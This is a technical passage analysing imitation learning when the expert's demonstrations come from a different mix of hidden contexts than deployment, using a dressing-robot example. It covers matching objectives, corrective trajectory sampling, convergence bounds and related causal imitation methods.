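For example, if the caregiver averaged 0.8 and patients' preferences change the reward by at most 0.05, a matching robot earns at least 0.7. In the two-context example, the closest common reward is 1/2 everywhere, so $\epsilon=1/2$ and the bound falls below zero. This agrees with Theorem 2, under which a matching policy can earn nothing there.

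An experiment by Tennenholtz and colleagues seems at first to support Theorem 3 as they stated it. An agent moves through four rooms on a 15-by-15 grid. It earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for hitting a mine, and either event ends the episode. The positions of the goal, the mine and the walls vary between episodes. The expert saw all three, but the demonstrations left out the walls. The researchers changed how often each wall layout occurred but kept the distribution of goals and mines fixed. The imitator did about equally well with and without the shift, again over five runs.

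The corrected result also predicts this if the goal is about equally easy to reach under different sets of layouts. The best achievable value then barely varies with the walls, and the shortfall is close to zero. A more demanding test would include layouts that block the way to the goal and that are common in the demonstrations but rare in deployment.

Even with a context-free reward, the dressing robot's makers would therefore need evidence that the caregiver's patients were about as easy to dress as the robot's will be.

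### What can replace the reward

Without a reward, an engineer needs other information to tell the right policy from the wrong ones. The available methods make different assumptions, and several address problems other than an unknown mix of contexts.

**A limit on the shift.** Tennenholtz and colleagues consider a known bound $\Gamma\ge 1$ on the odds ratio between the two context distributions:

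$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\rho_o(x)\,\big(1-\rho_e(x)\big)}{\rho_e(x)\,\big(1-\rho_o(x)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma\quad\text{for every context } x.$$

Even a rough bound can rule out a wrong policy. Suppose 70% of the robot's patients have $x_1$ and the recordings show $b$ in 70% of episodes. The swapped policy could only be the expert's if 30% of the expert's patients had $x_1$, an odds ratio of about 5.4. If an old admissions register shows that the expert's share was between 60% and 80%, $\Gamma$ is about 1.7, which rules out the swapped policy. However, if half of the robot's patients have $x_1$, the bound can't distinguish the two policies, because the right policy then requires a share of 70% among the expert's patients and the swapped policy requires 30%, which are equally far from one half.

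Theorem 5 uses the bound more crudely. It enlarges the ambiguity set to include every deterministic policy whose visitation distribution is within $\Gamma-1$ of the demonstrations at each state-action pair, and proves that this larger set contains the expert's policy. The learner searches the set by adding random noise of up to $\Gamma-1$ to the demonstration data, then picks a policy that does reasonably well across the candidates. In the example with 70% on both sides, the swapped policy differs from the data by 0.36 at its worst point, so the enlarged set excludes it only if $\Gamma$ is at most 1.36. With the register's bound of 1.7, the set would include it again. At $\Gamma=2$ the tolerance reaches 1, and since visitation shares lie between 0 and 1, the set excludes practically nothing. When there are few contexts, checking directly which context shares each candidate needs is much more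 informative than applying the theorem.

**Reconstructing the context.** The robot sees both the patient's impairment and the motion of the arm, so it can learn to recognise a tremor from the motion alone. Its makers could then label the old recordings and clone the caregiver separately for each kind of patient, and the shift would no longer matter. The labels depend somewhat on the mix of patients, but a bound $\Gamma$ on the odds ratio limits the error. With two contexts and $\Gamma=2$, if the motion identifies a tremor with 95% confidence in deployment, then by Bayes' rule it does so with at least 90% confidence in the recordings.

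For this to work, Tennenholtz and colleagues require that every trajectory identify some context with high probability under each candidate policy. This condition is too weak. The two-context example with equal shares satisfies it perfectly, because $b$ always means $x_1$ under the right policy and always means $x_2$ under the swapped policy. Each policy gives certain labels, but the two sets of labels contradict each other. The reconstruction helps only if all the candidate policies agree on the label, which in practice means that the context must show in the states and not just in the expert's choices. The researchers left further analysis of this approach to future work.

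Some recorded variables help predict the expert's action but did not influence it, and a policy that relies on them may fail when conditions change. If the engineer can draw a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, a graphical test called the sequential π-backdoor criterion selects the variables that are safe to use. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the criterion to a simulated four-legged robot that crosses a maze in a hidden wind. The expert sees which way the robot's body faces, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but the criterion excludes it.

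The experts and the imitators then faced a different distribution of winds. In the medium-sized maze, where the expert succeeded 87.6% of the time, all four standard imitation methods scored 0%. Without the compass, one of these methods, SQIL, scored 90.7%. SQIL runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a made-up reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own. The contrast was weak in the hardest task, a humanoid in a large maze, where the expert succeeded only 7% of the time and plain cloning with the misleading sensor succeeded 5% of the time.

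Tagor and colleagues also found that the methods with and without the misleading sensor did about equally well when the winds matched those in the demonstrations. A test in the expert's own environment would therefore not have revealed the problem. Their method needs the causal diagram in advance and assumes that influences reach only a limited number of steps ahead. Because it works by removing misleading information, it might remove a recorded variable that merely correlates with impairment in the dressing robot example, but it would not restore the missing information about the impairment itself.

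If a variable hidden from the learner affects the expert's action, the reward and the next state, there may be no safe set of variables. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden variables of this kind that change at every step. Suppose that in some state the expert gives a drug 70% of the time and earns 0.8 on average when it does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows what the drug would have done in the other 30% of cases, so always giving it could earn anything from 0.56 to 0.86. The researchers prove that when both the reward and the transitions are confounded in this way, there is always an environment consistent with the recordings in which no policy based on the observed state does as well as the expert.

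Ruan and colleagues have methods for cases where the hidden variable affects only the reward or only the transitions. The methods optimise against the worst environment that fits the data, and they guarantee expert performance only if the computed worst-case gap is zero or less. When the hidden variable affects only the reward, that gap is always positive in a one-step task where the expert varies its actions and some reward is possible.

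**Instruments.** Noise can also mislead an imitator. Suppose a patient's arm jerks. The jerk changes the arm's position and also drags the caregiver's hand, so the recordings pair that position with a movement the caregiver never intended. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate such noise from features that the expert sees and the learner doesn't. They assume that the noise simply adds to the intended action, and that noise at one moment is independent of noise $k$ or more steps earlier. The recorded history up to $k$ steps ago, $h_{t-k}$, can then serve as an instrument, which is a variable that helps to predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. The policy they look for satisfies

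$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\,\big|\,h_{t-k}\big]=0,$$

where $h_t$ is the full history so far. Their algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to predict the current history and action from the older history. It then fits a policy to these predictions, in which the noise averages out. A larger $k$ makes the independence assumption safer, but the older history then predicts the present less well and the estimate gets worse. In their experiments, which included standard simulated robots, DML-IL did better than earlier causal methods.

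The method removes the noise but doesn't handle a context shift. For features that only the expert saw, Shao and colleagues try to learn the expert's average action given the history, and that average depends on the expert's mix of contexts. In the two-context example, the history before the first action contains nothing about the patient, so the average puts 70% on $b$, which is what a clone would learn.

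*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* uses noisy readings as proxies for a hidden condition that the expert reacted to. Its method, CausIL, requires that the readings be independent of the observed states given the hidden condition, and that earlier observed states affect the expert's action only through the current state and the hidden condition. CausIL then estimates which action the expert would choose most often in a given state if the hidden condition varied as it does in the whole population. In tests on partly simulated hospital data, it withstood distribution shift better than cloning.

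The most common choice does not change if a hospital recalibrates its instruments, because the policy no longer uses the readings. It can change if the mix of patients changes. The rule is to choose $b$ for everyone when applied to the recordings in which 70% of the choices are $b$. That earns 0.63 if 70% of the deployment patients have $x_1$ and 0.27 if 30% do.

**Asking the expert again** needs the fewest assumptions about the shift. In the two-context example, the learner only has to ask what the caregiver would do for a patient with $x_1$. The answer separates the right policy from the swapped one, whatever the mix of patients was or will be. With more contexts, the learner needs an answer for each situation where the remaining candidate policies disagree. Shao and colleagues note that querying the expert, as DAgger does, can be effective against hidden confounders. If the caregiver has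 gone, the robot could still tell the right policy from the swapped one by playing $b$ for one patient with $x_1$ and observing whether it earns a reward.

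## Adding the reward and reweighting the demonstrations

One rewarded attempt is enough to resolve the two-context example, but a dressing robot has far more to learn. It chooses a movement at every step and may get no reward until the sleeve reaches the hand, so if it starts with random movements, it could go a long time without any useful reward. Its makers would like to use the recordings to shorten this search and the reward to correct any errors the robot learns from them.

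### The fixed matching objective

The simplest combination is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for differing from the demonstrations as recorded. Tennenholtz and colleagues start from this fixed matching objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; v(\pi)-\lambda\, D_f\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}\,\big\|\,d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the difference between the learner's visitation distribution in deployment and that of the recordings, and $\lambda>0$ sets the penalty's weight.

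The penalty is an $f$-divergence, which measures how far a distribution $p$ is from a distribution $q$ by looking at their ratio:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z q(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right).$$

The function $f$ is convex, and $f(1)=0$ makes the divergence zero when the two distributions are equal. Choosing $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between $p$ and $q$. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(u)=(u-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence.

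A robot can't compute this sum directly, because its positions vary continuously and hardly any recorded state ever recurs exactly. The variational form of the divergence needs only samples from the two distributions:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q)=\sup_{g}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[g(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[f^*(g(z))]\Big\},\qquad f^*(y)=\sup_u\,\{uy-f(u)\}.$$

The function $g$, in practice a neural network, scores each state-action pair. After training, the score is high for pairs the learner visits more often than the expert did and low for pairs it visits less often. The learner can then use any reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the augmented reward $r(s,a,x)-\lambda g(s,a)$.

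With a context shift, this objective can make the learner permanently worse. Suppose that 30% of deployment patients have $x_1$, while 70% of the recordings show $b$. Each episode is a single choice that earns 1 if it is right for the patient and 0 otherwise. The best policy plays $b$ for 30% of patients and has value 1. Its total variation distance from the recordings is 0.4.

To get closer to the recordings, the learner has to play $b$ for patients who need $c$. Each extra percentage point of $b$ costs 0.01 in reward and saves $0.01\lambda$ in penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the learner keeps the best policy. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it copies the 70%, which means playing $b$ for every patient with $x_1$ and for four in seven of the others. Its value falls from 1 to 0.6. (In the longer version of the example, where $\gamma=0.9$ and the reward starts at the second step, the threshold is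 0.9 and the value falls from 0.9 to 0.54.)

This follows from the augmented reward. With total variation, the best $g$ is $\tfrac12$ for actions the learner plays more often than they appear in the recordings and $-\tfrac12$ for actions it plays less often. For a patient who needs $c$, the augmented reward is therefore $1-\lambda/2$ for the right action and $\lambda/2$ for the wrong one. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, the wrong action has the higher reward.

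The $\chi^2$ divergence, which Tennenholtz and colleagues used in their experiments, lowers the learner's value more gradually. In this example, the learner still chooses the best policy up to $\lambda\approx 0.26$. Beyond that, the learner's value is $0.6+0.105/\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Value with total variation | Value with $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
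| 10 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

There is a limit to the harm. The solution has to score at least as well on the objective as the expert's own policy does, so it can lose at most

$$\lambda\,D_f\big(d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_o}\,\big\|\,d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}\big)$$

in value. Without a shift this is zero and any $\lambda$ is safe. In the example with total variation it is $0.4\lambda$. An engineer who doesn't know the shift doesn't know this number either, and so can't tell in advance which values of $\lambda$ are safe.

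### The reweighted matching objective

The expert's actions were right for each patient, and only the mix of patients misleads the learner. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore let the mix vary. Their reweighted matching objective compares the learner with whichever mix $\rho_s$ makes the expert's behaviour look most like the learner's:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; v(\pi)-\lambda\,\min_{\rho_s} D_f\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}\,\big\|\,d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_s}\big).$$

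Under the support condition, $\rho_s$ can equal the deployment mix $\rho_o$, and the penalty for the expert's policy is then zero. No policy has a higher value or a negative penalty, so the expert's policy solves the problem for every $\lambda$. Every other solution must also be optimal, because the penalty can't offset a lower value.

The penalty is the distance, as measured by the chosen divergence, from the learner's visitation distribution to the closest one the expert could have under some mix of patients. Geometrically, the expert's visitation distribution for each kind of patient is a point, and the possible mixes give all the weighted averages of these points, which form their convex hull. With two kinds of patient, the hull is the line segment between the two points, and with three it is usually a triangle.

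In the one-step example, the two points are "always $b$" and "always $c$". Any policy plays $b$ for some share of patients and $c$ for the rest, so its distribution is on the segment between them. The penalty is therefore zero for every policy, including the swapped one, which earns nothing. This leaves only the reward in the objective, so the recordings have no effect.

We now add a third action, $d$, that is never right for any patient. The expert never plays it, so the hull is still the segment between $b$ and $c$. A policy that plays $d$ for a share $p_d$ of patients is at total variation distance $p_d$ from this segment. The penalty therefore adds $\lambda$ for each use of $d$ and does not distinguish $b$ from $c$, so the recordings rule out only $d$. A learner that tries untested actions in random order averages one failure per kind of patient when choosing among three actions, and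 half a failure when choosing between two.

Real tasks have many more actions like $d$, since most robot arm movements don't help to dress a patient. The hull also limits how often the learner does things that the expert did with every patient. Suppose the caregiver spent between 5% and 20% of the time supporting the elbow, depending on the impairment. The average for any mix of patients stays within this range, so a robot that supports the elbow 40% of the time has a total variation penalty of at least $0.2\lambda$. But the limit applies only to the average over patients, so a robot that spends 15% of its time supporting elbows may have no penalty even if it does so only with patients who don't need it.

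### Corrective trajectory sampling

The learner can't compute the corners of the hull because the recordings don't identify the patients. Proposition 2 of Tennenholtz and colleagues offers a way around this. Because the context stays fixed throughout an episode, changing the mix of contexts has the same effect as reweighting whole recordings.

Suppose 70 of 100 recordings show $b$ and 30 show $c$. To represent a clinic where 30% of patients need $b$, we give each recording of $b$ a weight of $0.3/70\approx 0.004$ and each recording of $c$ a weight of $0.7/30\approx 0.023$. In general, a recording's weight is proportional to $\rho_s(x)/\rho_e(x)$ for its patient's context $x$. These ratios are unknown, but the learner can search for the weights that bring the recordings closest to its own behaviour. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this search corrective trajectory sampling.

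The search has more freedom when it weights individual recordings than when it weights kinds of patient. In the earlier example, the caregiver's first pull snagged on half of patients with tremor and on a tenth of the others. No mix of these patients would produce snags more than half the time, but weighting individual recordings can produce any share of snags. With enough recordings, the expert's policy still has no penalty, so the optimum is safe. But the penalty rules out fewer bad policies than the exact objective would.

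The practical algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The learner acts in the deployment environment with its current policy and stores the states and actions. In the experiments, each round collected 19,200 steps.
2. It generates a number of candidate sets of weights for the recordings and makes a copy of the network $g$ for each set.
3. It trains each copy on two samples, one from its own stored steps and one from the expert's steps, drawn according to that copy's weights. This gives an estimate of the divergence for each set of weights.
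4. It keeps the copy with the smallest estimated divergence and uses it to compute the augmented reward $r-\lambda g$.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on the augmented reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that limits how much each update changes the policy.

Only the first step requires interaction with patients, since the search for weights needs only computation. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this loop converges, and that the number of samples it needs for an accuracy of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

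The $\chi^2$ and Kullback–Leibler divergences become infinite as soon as the learner does something that appears in none of the recordings, such as playing $d$. To stabilise training, the researchers instead compared the learner with a blend of 10% expert steps and 90% of the learner's own steps. The ratio inside the divergence then never exceeds 10/9, so the $\chi^2$ penalty never exceeds $\lambda/9$, whatever the learner does. A value of $\lambda$ that works with the blend may be far too large without it.

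Anyone who implements the method should also check the signs. As printed, the formulas for both objectives add $\lambda g$ to the reward, although the variational form requires subtracting it. Even with this corrected, the printed reweighted objective selects the weights that fit worst. The full pseudocode subtracts $\lambda g$ but keeps the copy of the network with the lowest training loss. The loss is minus the estimated divergence, so this rule also selects the worst fit. The explanation in the text and the shorter pseudocode both use the smallest divergence, which the optimality argument also requires. With the worst-fitting weights, total variation as the divergence and $\lambda$ above 1, the learner in the one-step example would play $b$ for half its patients and earn 0.8 instead of 1.

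### Why random weights are a poor search

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe drawing the candidate weights uniformly at random from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1. This almost never produces a mix far from the original one, even though every mix is possible.

Suppose that 20 of 100 recordings show patients with tremor, and that 80% of deployment patients have tremor. The search must find weights that give these 20 recordings a total of about 0.8. If the weights are sampled uniformly, this total follows a Beta(20, 80) distribution, with mean 0.20 and standard deviation 0.04. The target is 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that a draw reaches it is about 2 in $10^{38}$. In 10,000 draws, the largest total would typically be around 0.37.

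More recordings make this worse. With 1,000 recordings, 200 of them with tremor, the total weight on the tremor recordings still has a mean of 0.20, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.013. The random weights average out, so every candidate is close to the original data and the method reverts to the fixed matching objective, with some of the same bias. In the one-step example with 70 recordings of $b$ and 30 of $c$, the lowest total weight on $b$ in 10,000 draws would be around 0.52. With total variation and $\lambda$ above 1, the learner would copy that share and earn about 0.78.

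Tennenholtz and colleagues used Nevergrad, a library of gradient-free optimisers, with a budget of 10,000 evaluations. These optimisers can use earlier results to choose better candidates, so the calculation above doesn't apply. Training ran for 5 million steps, or about 260 rounds of 19,200. If each round used the full budget, one run would have evaluated about 2.6 million sets of weights.

A gradient method should need less computation. For a fixed network $g$, the term that involves the recordings is a weighted sum of one number per recording, the average of $f^*(g)$ over that recording's steps. The learner can compute these numbers once, shift weight towards the recordings where they are highest, then update $g$ and repeat. The exact divergence is convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one, but errors in the network's estimate of the divergence can still shift the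 weights in the wrong direction.

Even perfect weights reduce the amount of usable data. If 20 of the 100 recordings carry 80% of the weight, the effective sample size, by the usual measure, is only about 31. A search over 100 free weights can also fit random variation in the learner's latest episodes, in addition to the real mix of patients.

### The experiments with reward

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested the method on four simulated care tasks: feeding, giving a drink, bathing and dressing. In the deployment population, 40% of patients had limited movement, 30% weakness, 20% tremor and 10% no impairment. To create a shift of strength $\beta$, they drew each of the expert's patients from a different population with probability $\beta$ and from the deployment population otherwise. In one of these other populations, 70% of patients had tremor, most were male instead of female, and both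 men and women weighed 10 kg more on average. With that population, 35% of the expert's patients had tremor at $\beta=0.3$ and 60% at $\beta=0.8$. Every impairment still occurred in the recordings, as the support condition requires.

The expert trained with a reward that increased as the robot got closer to its goal, but the researchers removed this part of the reward for the learner, which made its task harder. The demonstrations therefore contained information about where to go that the learner's reward rarely provided. Demonstrations should be especially useful here, so the results may not carry over to tasks where the reward already guides the learner well.

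In all four tasks, the same algorithm found better policies with recordings than without them, whether it used corrective trajectory sampling or ordinary sampling of the recordings. The size of the shift strongly affected success in feeding and drinking as well as in dressing, and the researchers conclude that correcting for it may improve results significantly. They averaged five runs per setting and present the results as training curves, without a table of scores.

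The reweighted objective gives no help in the two-context example, but the recordings helped here, probably because the care tasks have many actions like $d$. Whatever the patient's impairment, the spoon has to reach the mouth, and most arm movements do not bring it there. The recordings rule out many of these movements under any mix of patients. This would also explain why uncorrected recordings helped despite the shift.

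The recommender system was a more direct test of the correction, because imitation without reward had failed there under a severe shift. With reward and corrective trajectory sampling, the learner benefited from the demonstrations despite the strong shift. These results were also averages over five runs.

The experiments leave some practical questions open. For the care tasks, the figures show the reward-only baseline as a horizontal line at its score instead of a learning curve. Readers can see that the learners with recordings overtook that score, but can't compare the two in the first few hundred episodes, when a bad penalty would do most of its harm. The researchers chose $\chi^2$ because it worked best among the divergences they compared on the bathing task without reward or shift. They set $\lambda$ adaptively to keep the reward and the penalty on a similar scale, so the results don't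 show how sensitive the method is to the choice of a fixed $\lambda$.

The reported results include the learners' performance but not the weights the search found. A simulator gives access to the context of every recorded patient, so a replication could add up the weight on patients with tremor and compare it with their share in deployment. If the total stayed near their share in the expert's demonstrations, the benefit would have to come from something other than correcting for the shift.

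### Later tests of related methods

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a direct comparison of corrective trajectory sampling with newer methods. Later work has tested related ideas under different conditions.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of reweighting. Its learner has no reward and can't practise. The recordings show the right action in every state but contain some states too often, as might happen if the camera in one room recorded more frequently than the others. The method, DrilDICE, first presented in 2024, trains a clone with extra weight on the states where the clone currently makes the most errors. It allows only weightings that are close to the data and that some policy could produce in the environment.

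They compared this worst-case weighting with a best-case weighting, which favours the states where the clone already does well. On simulated robots with deliberately unbalanced data, best-case weighting scored below plain cloning in all 18 settings, and worst-case weighting scored highest in 17. For a two-legged walker with data split evenly between common and unusual states, best-case weighting scored 8, plain cloning 23, distribution matching 30 and worst-case weighting 74, on a scale where the expert scores 100. The differences were much smaller in a simple grid world, where best-case weighting was a close second.

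Corrective trajectory sampling also chooses the weights most favourable to the learner. Seo and colleagues' results suggest that the method may give little guidance early in training, before the learner has earned much reward. The results don't show that it fails, because those learners had no reward and the method relies on reward to correct the learner's mistakes.

Using worst-case weights instead of its best-fitting ones would not solve this. Seo and colleagues assume that the recorded state is enough to determine the expert's action, which is false if the caregiver reacted to an unrecorded impairment. Tagor and colleagues construct a one-step route choice in which the expert acts on hidden information and the recorded states have the right frequencies. In their example, a class of methods that protect against shifts in the states returns the same policy as plain cloning.

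Recordings that include rewards can also mislead a learner. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives an example with two actions, one of which is better in every case. The better action succeeds 1/4 of the time in the hard third of cases and 1/2 of the time in the easy two thirds. The recorded decision-maker uses it only in the hard cases, and uses the worse action in the easy ones, where it succeeds 1/3 of the time. In the recordings, the better action therefore succeeds 1/4 of the time and the worse one 1/3, and more recordings of the same kind only make a learner more certain of the wrong answer.

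*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) uses such data differently, to construct a shaping function, which is a term added to the reward to guide a learner towards good states. Hidden factors affected the action, the reward and the next state in the data. The paper's model allows these factors to change at every step, whereas a patient's impairment lasts for the whole episode. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) also combines demonstrations with the learner's own experience when hidden differences between tasks affect what the expert did.

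Linial and colleagues also tested learners that combine recordings of this kind with practice in a flawed simulator. The task was to make a simulated two-legged robot run. The simulator had twice the correct gravity, and the researchers deleted from the recordings a variable that the recorded agent had used. Learning from half-expert recordings alone gave a score of 74, again on a scale where the expert scores 100, and learning from the simulator alone gave 35. Two methods that used both scored 27 and 19, worse than either source alone. When the researchers deleted a less important variable instead, one method scored 99 and the other 34.

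These scores are averages over three runs. The setting differs from the dressing robot's because the recordings included rewards and the learner practised in a simulator with the wrong physics. Neither method reweights recordings to correct for a context shift. Still, adding recordings to the simulator lowered the score from 35 to 27 in one case and to 19 in the other, which is a reason to run the reward-only baseline before trusting any combination of the two sources.

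## What the convergence theorem proves and what it assumes

Adding recordings can make a learner worse, but Tennenholtz and colleagues offer a proof (Theorem 4) that the recordings can't do lasting harm, whatever the size of the context shift. The proof covers an idealised version of their algorithm, which solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to accuracy $1/\sqrt{k}$ in round $k$. According to the theorem, this version finds an $\epsilon$-optimal solution of the reweighted matching objective, meaning one that scores within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, and the number of samples it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

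### Turning the objective into ordinary reinforcement learning

A policy's value is linear in its visitation distribution, because the value is the sum of each reward times the share of time spent earning it. The penalty for differing from the demonstrations is not linear, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't handle it directly. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) show how to minimise a convex function of the visitation distribution by running an ordinary algorithm many times with different rewards.

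A function is convex if its value at the average of two points is never above the average of its values at those points. To see that the reweighted penalty is convex, take two policies with visitation distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the expert mixes closest to them. Every $f$-divergence satisfies

$$D_f\Big(\tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{q_1+q_2}{2}\Big)\;\le\;\tfrac12 D_f(p_1\|q_1)+\tfrac12 D_f(p_2\|q_2).$$

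The average of $q_1$ and $q_2$ is also a possible expert mix, since it averages the two mixes of patients. The penalty at the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$ is therefore at most the left-hand side, which proves convexity.

A convex function can be approximated from below by its tangents, which are linear. This turns the problem into a game between two algorithms. In each round, the "cost player" picks a tangent, which assigns a cost $g(s,a)$ to every state-action pair. The "policy player" then looks for the policy with the highest return under the augmented reward $r-\lambda g$, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

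The cost player in Theorem 4 uses follow-the-leader, which averages the learner's visitation distributions from all earlier rounds and returns the gradient of the penalty at that average. The policy player uses an approximate best response, which solves the current round's problem to the required accuracy without using earlier rounds.

A player's average regret is how much worse it does per round than if it had made the best single choice in every round. Zahavy and colleagues use an earlier result that the average of the visitation distributions falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets.

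The guarantee applies to this average, not to the last policy. To get the guaranteed performance, the robot would keep every policy, draw one at random for each patient and follow it until the patient is dressed. Some of these policies may be poor. If the average loss in reward is 0.05, up to half of the policies could each lose 0.1.

### Where the fourth power comes from

If the policy player solves round $k$ to accuracy $1/\sqrt{k}$, its average regret over $K$ rounds is at most

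$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\;\le\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

The proof assumes that the cost player's average regret also falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ therefore takes $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to a constant factor.

Solving one reinforcement learning problem to accuracy $\epsilon_k$ takes about $m/\epsilon_k^2$ samples, where $m$ depends on the size of the problem. Round $k$ therefore costs about $mk$ samples, and the total is

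$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} mk\;\approx\;\frac{mK^2}{2},\qquad\text{which grows as } \frac{1}{\epsilon^4}.$$

The next table sets the other constants to 1 and compares this total with that of a single run of the same subroutine on the reward alone.

| Accuracy $\epsilon$ | Rounds | Samples with demonstrations | Samples with reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | $5{,}050\,m$ | $100\,m$ |
| 0.05 | 400 | $80{,}200\,m$ | $400\,m$ |
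| 0.02 | 2,500 | $3{,}126{,}250\,m$ | $2{,}500\,m$ |

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the demonstrations slow learning down. But the reward-only baseline is the better choice based on the guarantees alone.

The full bound in Zahavy and colleagues also grows with the number of state-action pairs, where each state includes the context, and with $1/\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Halving $\delta$ multiplies the bound by about 16. The bound assumes that the cost player has the learner's exact visitation distribution, so it doesn't count the further samples that the learner needs in practice to estimate this distribution.

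Newer methods need fewer samples because they reuse data from earlier rounds. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) proves a rate of $1/\epsilon^2$ for a wide class of such objectives, up to an error that depends on the set of policies. It counts the samples needed to estimate the visitation distribution, and its guarantee is again for a random mixture of policies.

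Their result doesn't directly cover the reweighted objective. It requires each state-action pair's cost to depend on only a few entries of the visitation distribution. With the reweighted penalty, every cost depends on the best-fitting mix of patients, which depends on everything the learner does. Even if someone extended the result, the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate would only match the rate for learning from reward alone.

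### No lasting harm, but no proven speed-up

Let $P(\pi)$ be the reweighted penalty of a policy before multiplying by $\lambda$. Under the support condition, the expert's policy has the optimal value $v^*$ and no penalty, so the highest possible score is $v^*$. An $\epsilon$-optimal solution therefore satisfies

$$\big(v^*-v(\pi)\big)+\lambda P(\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon.$$

Neither term on the left can be negative, so the policy loses at most $\epsilon$ in true reward. This bound holds for any $\lambda$ and any context shift that meets the support condition. The fixed matching objective has no such guarantee.

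The theorem assumes a subroutine that can already solve reinforcement learning problems. The subroutine needs little accuracy in the first rounds. If scores lie between 0 and 1, any policy is accurate enough in round 1. By round 100, the subroutine has to find a policy that scores within 0.1 of the best one, and the proof allows for as many samples to do this as it would without any demonstrations.

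Zahavy and colleagues note that if exploration is hard, the subroutine must be able to handle it. The theorem therefore assumes a solution to the exploration problem, which the dressing robot's recordings were meant to make easier.

The bound also can't show how much the recordings help. In the one-step example with two holds, $b$ and $c$, the recordings have no effect on learning, yet the theorem gives the same $1/\epsilon^4$ rate. Tennenholtz and colleagues leave open whether the recordings speed up learning, and when the shift is unknown, they don't always do so.

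### What happens when an assumption fails

When an assumption is false, the earlier limit on the harm from the fixed matching objective still applies in a more general form. Let $\pi^*$ now be the best policy in deployment, whether or not the expert followed it, and let $P$ be any penalty that is never negative. If $\pi_\lambda$ maximises $v(\pi)-\lambda P(\pi)$, the same argument gives

$$v(\pi_\lambda)\;\ge\;v(\pi^*)-\lambda P(\pi^*).$$

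The theorem's assumptions make the best policy's penalty zero. The following examples use total variation as the divergence and show how this penalty can become positive.

**The expert must be optimal in every context.** Suppose the caregiver chooses correctly between $b$ and $c$ but succeeds with only 80% of patients. A third hold, which the caregiver never learned, would succeed with all of them. Each use of the third hold gains 0.2 in expected reward and adds $\lambda$ in penalty. If $\lambda$ is above 0.2, the robot never adopts this hold, and its expected reward stays at 0.8. The same can happen if the caregiver was aiming for speed and the robot is rewarded for comfort.

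**The learner must see the context in deployment.** Suppose the robot can't tell two equally common kinds of patient apart. Then $b$ and $c$ each succeed half the time, while a cautious hold would succeed with 90% of patients of either kind. The caregiver never needed the cautious hold, because it could see whether $b$ or $c$ was right. If $\lambda$ is above 0.4, the robot guesses between $b$ and $c$ and earns 0.5 instead of 0.9.

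**Every deployment context must occur in the expert's environment.** If the caregiver only met patients who need $b$, every recording shows $b$. If 30% of the robot's patients need $c$ and $\lambda$ is above 1, the robot plays $b$ for everyone and earns 0.7 instead of 1.

**Once the context is fixed, the dynamics must be the same in the demonstrations and at deployment.** Suppose the caregiver's first pull snagged the sleeve 10% of the time in the recordings, but the same pull snags 40% of the time on the new clinic's stickier gowns. If the sleeve then stays snagged or free until the episode ends, and $\gamma=0.9$, even a perfect copy of the caregiver is at distance $0.9\times0.3=0.27$ from the recordings. If copying the caregiver is still the best policy, the robot can lose up to $0.27\lambda$ by choosing a different policy that matches the recordings more closely.

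**The theorem assumes an unlimited number of recordings.** Reweighting recordings is equivalent to changing the mix of patients only in that limit. If 2% of the caregiver's patients had a certain impairment, there is a 13% chance that 100 recordings include none of them. If that happens, the support condition fails in the data even though it holds for the clinic.

The theorem's algorithm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the best policy visits a state-action pair that no recording contains. The bound then doesn't limit the loss. With total variation, which never exceeds 1, the loss is at most $\lambda$ however bad the recordings are.

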